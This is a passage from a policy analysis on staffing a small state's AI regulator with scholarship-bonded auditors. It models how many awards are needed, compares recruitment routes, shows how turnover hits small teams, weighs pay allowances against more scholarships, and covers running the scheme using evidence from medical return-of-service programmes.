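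Moving abroad is also simpler for an engineer than for a doctor, who often has to requalify. Canadian figures illustrate how hard that can be. *A qualitative study of factors influencing different generations of Newfoundland and Saskatchewan* reports that only 0.6 percent of Canadian doctors in one survey had moved to another country in the previous two years, though the survey probably missed many who had left for good. Rural doctors changed jobs far more often, and various reports put the share who leave each year at 18 to 30 percent. Doctors still leave poorer countries in large numbers despite the need to requalify. An AI auditor with a good degree does not have to requalify, and Britain's AI Security Institute will sponsor her visa.

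Finally, an AI auditor's skills go out of date faster than a doctor's. A family doctor trained in 2017 can still treat most of her patients well in 2026, but someone who learned to test AI systems in 2017 and then stopped learning could not evaluate a modern chatbot. A nine-year bond on the Japanese model would therefore need to include regular retraining, which would also make the auditor more attractive to other employers. Without retraining, she might stay because nobody else wanted to hire her, and the regulator could have a high retention rate while gradually losing the ability to do its work.

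## A staffing plan for a small regulator, worked through

Suppose a small state wants a regulator with 12 technical staff, within the range of five to 31 that the jobs other than testing frontier models seem to need. It recruits through scholarships, and each graduate owes four years of service. The team size, the four-year bond, the costs and the chances of leaving are illustrative assumptions. The two completion rates come from medical programmes. One is Bärnighausen and Bloom's pooled estimate of 71 percent, which is probably too high, and the other is the 24.3 percent that Mabunda and colleagues found in two South African provinces.

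### How many scholarships it takes

Once as many people join each year as leave, the size of a team is the number who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. If 1.5 people join every year and each stays for eight years, the regulator has 12 staff. For scholars, this gives:

staff = awards per year × completion rate × (bond years + q/(1 − q))

Here q is the chance that someone whose bond has ended will stay for another year. The last term is the average number of years people stay after the bond. A share q of them stay at least one extra year, q² at least two, q³ at least three, and so on, so the average is S = q + q² + q³ + … Multiplying by q gives qS = q² + q³ + … Subtracting this from S leaves only the first term, so S − qS = q and S = q/(1 − q). People stay an average of four years after the bond if q is 0.8, and one year if q is 0.5.

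The table shows how many scholarships the government has to award each year to keep 12 staff.

| Completion rate | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 24.3% | 6.2 | 9.9 |

The bottom row is too pessimistic because the formula counts people who break their bonds as serving no time. Of the 704 defaulters in the South African study, 429 served part of the period they owed. If each served the midpoint of their published band, the 704 averaged about 1.3 years. Counting that time reduces the 6.2 awards to about 4.2. But 70 percent of the defaulters served a year or less, and an AI auditor who leaves that early has only just learned the job.

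There is little evidence for choosing q. NSF's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026) gives the time that 440 graduates of the American CyberCorps programme spent in their first job, which works out at about 3.2 years on average. If they owed two years each, which is a guess, they stayed about 1.2 years longer than required, and q was about 0.55. Like the 2023 survey, these figures cover only the first job, so the true q for staying in government is probably higher.

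The formula also assumes the chance of leaving is the same every year. Suppose instead that half of the auditors leave as soon as their bonds end, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year after that. The average stay after the bond is then five years, and at a 71 percent completion rate the regulator needs only 1.9 awards a year. Losing many people when their bonds end therefore does less damage than it seems, provided the others tend to stay for years.

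### How long the first auditors take to arrive

South African officials quoted in *Are return-of-service bursaries an effective investment to build health workforce capacity?* put the average funding period at six years for medicine and four for most other degrees. A school-leaver who wins a scholarship in 2027 and studies for four years will graduate in 2031, more than three years after the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply. She may then wait for a job. NSF reports that 55 percent of CyberCorps graduates who started work between 2015 and 2025 did so within three months, but 3 percent took more than a year and a half. Once hired, she will need perhaps a year to learn the work.

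The team grows slowly even after that. With 2.1 awards a year, a 71 percent completion rate and q at 0.8, the regulator would have six of these auditors in 2034, about nine in 2037 and only ten in 2040. Doubling the awards for the first four years would bring the team to 12 by 2034, but all 12 auditors' bonds would end within four years of one another.

A one-year master's degree for someone already in public service is much quicker. A bank examiner who leaves in autumn 2027 is back a year later. Default may be lower too. Mabunda and colleagues cite a Sri Lankan programme in which medical specialists sign up after their first training, where default rates were only 11 to 13 percent over 29 years. Singapore's Public Service Commission offers both routes. Its undergraduate scholars can study in an English-speaking country for up to four years and then owe six years of service, while its master's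 scholars study for up to two years and owe three.

Hiring from abroad is the quickest way to add staff, if the regulator recruits faster than Ireland's railway regulator has. Foreign specialists don't need scholarships, but they have fewer ties to the country and may leave when their contracts end.

The next table compares the routes, with q at 0.8 throughout. The 88 percent completion rate for officials comes from the Sri Lankan figures, and two years is about the longest that a bond on a €100,000 degree can keep someone who has an offer from London.

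| Route | Completion rate | Years owed | Awards or hires a year for 12 staff | First person at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-leaver, four-year degree | 71% | 4 | 2.1 | 2031 |
| Serving official, one-year master's | 88% | 2 | 2.3 | 2028 |
| Specialist from abroad, one-year contract | 100% | 1 | 2.4 | 2027 |

The routes need similar numbers of people, but sending 2.1 school-leavers a year means paying for about eight students at once, compared with two or three officials on the second route. Each of those officials, however, leaves a gap in another public body for a year, and a country of 300,000 people may have only a few dozen suitable candidates.

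Combining the routes works better than relying on one. Scholarships for one school-leaver and one serving official a year would eventually supply about 11 staff, and the regulator could fill the twelfth post with successive foreign specialists. In the first few years it would need three or four of those specialists, who could also teach the returning officials. Both scholars would fail to complete their service in only about 3 or 4 percent of years. If a government gave six awards a year with a 24.3 percent completion rate, about one annual group in five would have no completions.

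### Why an average is not enough

A formula for averages doesn't account for bad years, which matter more in a small team. Suppose each of six auditors independently has a 15 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that nobody leaves is 0.85⁶, or about 38 percent, and the chance that exactly one leaves is 6 × 0.15 × 0.85⁵, or about 40 percent. That leaves a 22 percent chance of losing two or more, which is at least a third of the team. In a team of 60 with the same turnover, the chance of losing at least a third is about 0.03 percent.

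Departures in a small office are probably not independent. One bank may hire two colleagues, or the first resignation may leave the others with too much work. Suppose that in one year out of ten a new employer arrives and raises each auditor's chance of leaving to 40 percent, while in other years that chance is slightly lower than before, keeping the average at 15 percent. The chance of losing two or more auditors stays at about 22 percent, but the chance of losing at least half the team rises from about 5 percent to 7 percent.

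The regulator can protect itself by employing more auditors than it needs. If it needs six and cannot replace anyone during the year, starting with six gives it only a 38 percent chance of still having six at the end. With seven the chance is 72 percent, and with eight it is about 89 percent. A state that cannot afford two spare auditors could share them with its neighbours.

### More scholarships or higher pay

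A government short of auditors can award more scholarships or raise auditors' pay so that fewer leave. At an assumed €100,000 each, awarding enough scholarships to maintain a staff of 12 costs €211,000 a year in the best case in the first table and €988,000 in the worst. If the auditors earn €60,000 each, the worst-case cost exceeds their combined salaries.

Suppose a pay allowance like the British institute's raised q from 0.5 to 0.8. With a 71 percent completion rate, the regulator would need about 1.3 fewer scholarships a year and save €127,000, enough for an allowance of about €10,600 for each of the 12 staff. With a 24.3 percent completion rate, it would save €370,000, or about €31,000 each. An allowance of €30,000 would therefore pay for itself at the lower completion rate but not at the higher one. If the allowance also stopped people from breaking their bonds, and so raised completion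 from 24.3 to 71 percent, the regulator would save about €776,000 a year, more than twice the allowance's €360,000 cost.

The government could instead pay the allowance only to people with at least four years' service. At q = 0.8 that would be half the team, so a €30,000 allowance would cost €180,000 a year. The steadier team would also have about one fewer beginner at any time, saving perhaps €54,000 in salary. Together with the €127,000 saved on scholarships, that would roughly cover the cost even in the good scheme. The allowance should depend on length of service, not on having held a scholarship. Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009), in *Designing financial-incentive programmes for return of medical service in underserved areas*, warn that paying scholars more than others who do the same work may be hard to justify.

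These calculations depend on how much €30,000 changes people's decisions, and nobody has measured that for AI auditors. If the €30,000 raised q only from 0.5 to 0.6, the saving on scholarships in the good scheme would be about €31,000, and funding more scholarships would be cheaper.

### Running the scheme

Bärnighausen and Bloom divide the management of a return-of-service programme into seven functions: financing, promotion, selection, placement, support, enforcement and evaluation. For a regulator with 12 staff, placement and evaluation matter most, because failures there can waste the money spent on everything else.

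Placement mainly means having a job ready. In the example, 1.5 people join each year and stay for eight years, so one year's graduates provide 12 person-years of work, as much as the whole team does in a year. If a hiring freeze turns away one year's graduates, the regulator loses a full year of work, spread over the next decade or more. Mabunda and colleagues report that budget shortfalls and short-term planning have left some funded graduates in southern Africa without posts. They recommend assigning each student to a place of work in advance, so that the government can plan the post and the salary. For a four-year degree, this would give the finance ministry four years' notice of each €60,000 salary.

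Where several authorities need auditors, as in Ireland, graduates should have some choice between them. Bärnighausen and Bloom think that doctors often leave their first site because the programme did not send them where they wanted to go. They suggest the method that American hospitals use to fill specialist training places, in which candidates and employers rank one another and a computer matches them. Two graduates and three authorities could agree on placements in a meeting, without a computer.

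Evaluation depends on keeping records. Few records in the southern African study were complete, partly because the offices that paid for the students coordinated poorly with those that employed them. Officials also typed the details by hand, and a misspelt name can make it easier for someone to default unnoticed. A small regulator could avoid these problems with one spreadsheet. Each row would hold a scholar's identity number, the cost of the award, the post reserved for her, the dates when her service starts and ends, and her employer on the same day each year, including the years after the bond. Officials in both the ministry that pays and the regulator that employs her should update it, so that the records are still kept if someone in either office resigns.

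States also need to define their placement and completion rates before publishing them. NSF reports that 95.3 percent of CyberCorps graduates have found a qualifying job, but that leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking within their 18-month limit. Including them lowers the rate to about 88 percent, although some of them will still find jobs. Rates are also uncertain when the numbers are small. If a state makes 21 awards over ten years and 15 scholars complete their service, the true completion rate could plausibly be from 50 to 86 percent. That range is narrow enough to rule out the South African result but too wide to show whether a change to the contract has helped.

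The remaining functions are easier at this scale, except for financing. Scholarships need money every year, and they are tempting to cut because the regulator does not feel the loss until years later. Bärnighausen and Bloom suggest that donors could pay into an endowment, a fund that spends only its returns. At an assumed return of 4 percent, a fund of about €5.3 million would pay for 2.1 scholarships a year indefinitely. Foreign donors may prefer this to an open-ended commitment.

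The government could promote the scholarships simply by visiting each secondary school and emailing the staff of the central bank and the statistics office. It should look for applicants with ties to the country. A South African study that Bärnighausen and Bloom cite found that doctors from rural areas were 3.5 times as likely as those from cities to be working in rural areas ten years after graduating. But Bärnighausen and Bloom point out that choosing such people adds to the supply only if they could not have paid for the degree without the scholarship.

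One auditor can support the students by phoning each of them every month. A scholarship scheme in South Africa's Umkhanyakude district gives each student a mentor, who visits the campus and has helped with problems such as poor accommodation or not having a computer. The regulator's mentor could also arrange summer work there, so that students know their future colleagues before choosing between the regulator and a company.

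Bärnighausen and Bloom advise enforcing service obligations through institutions that already collect debts, such as the tax authority, instead of building a new office. That suits a regulator with no staff to spare, at least for scholars who are still in the country. They also mention withholding a graduate's diploma until she has served, but a small state cannot easily do this when a foreign university awards the degree.
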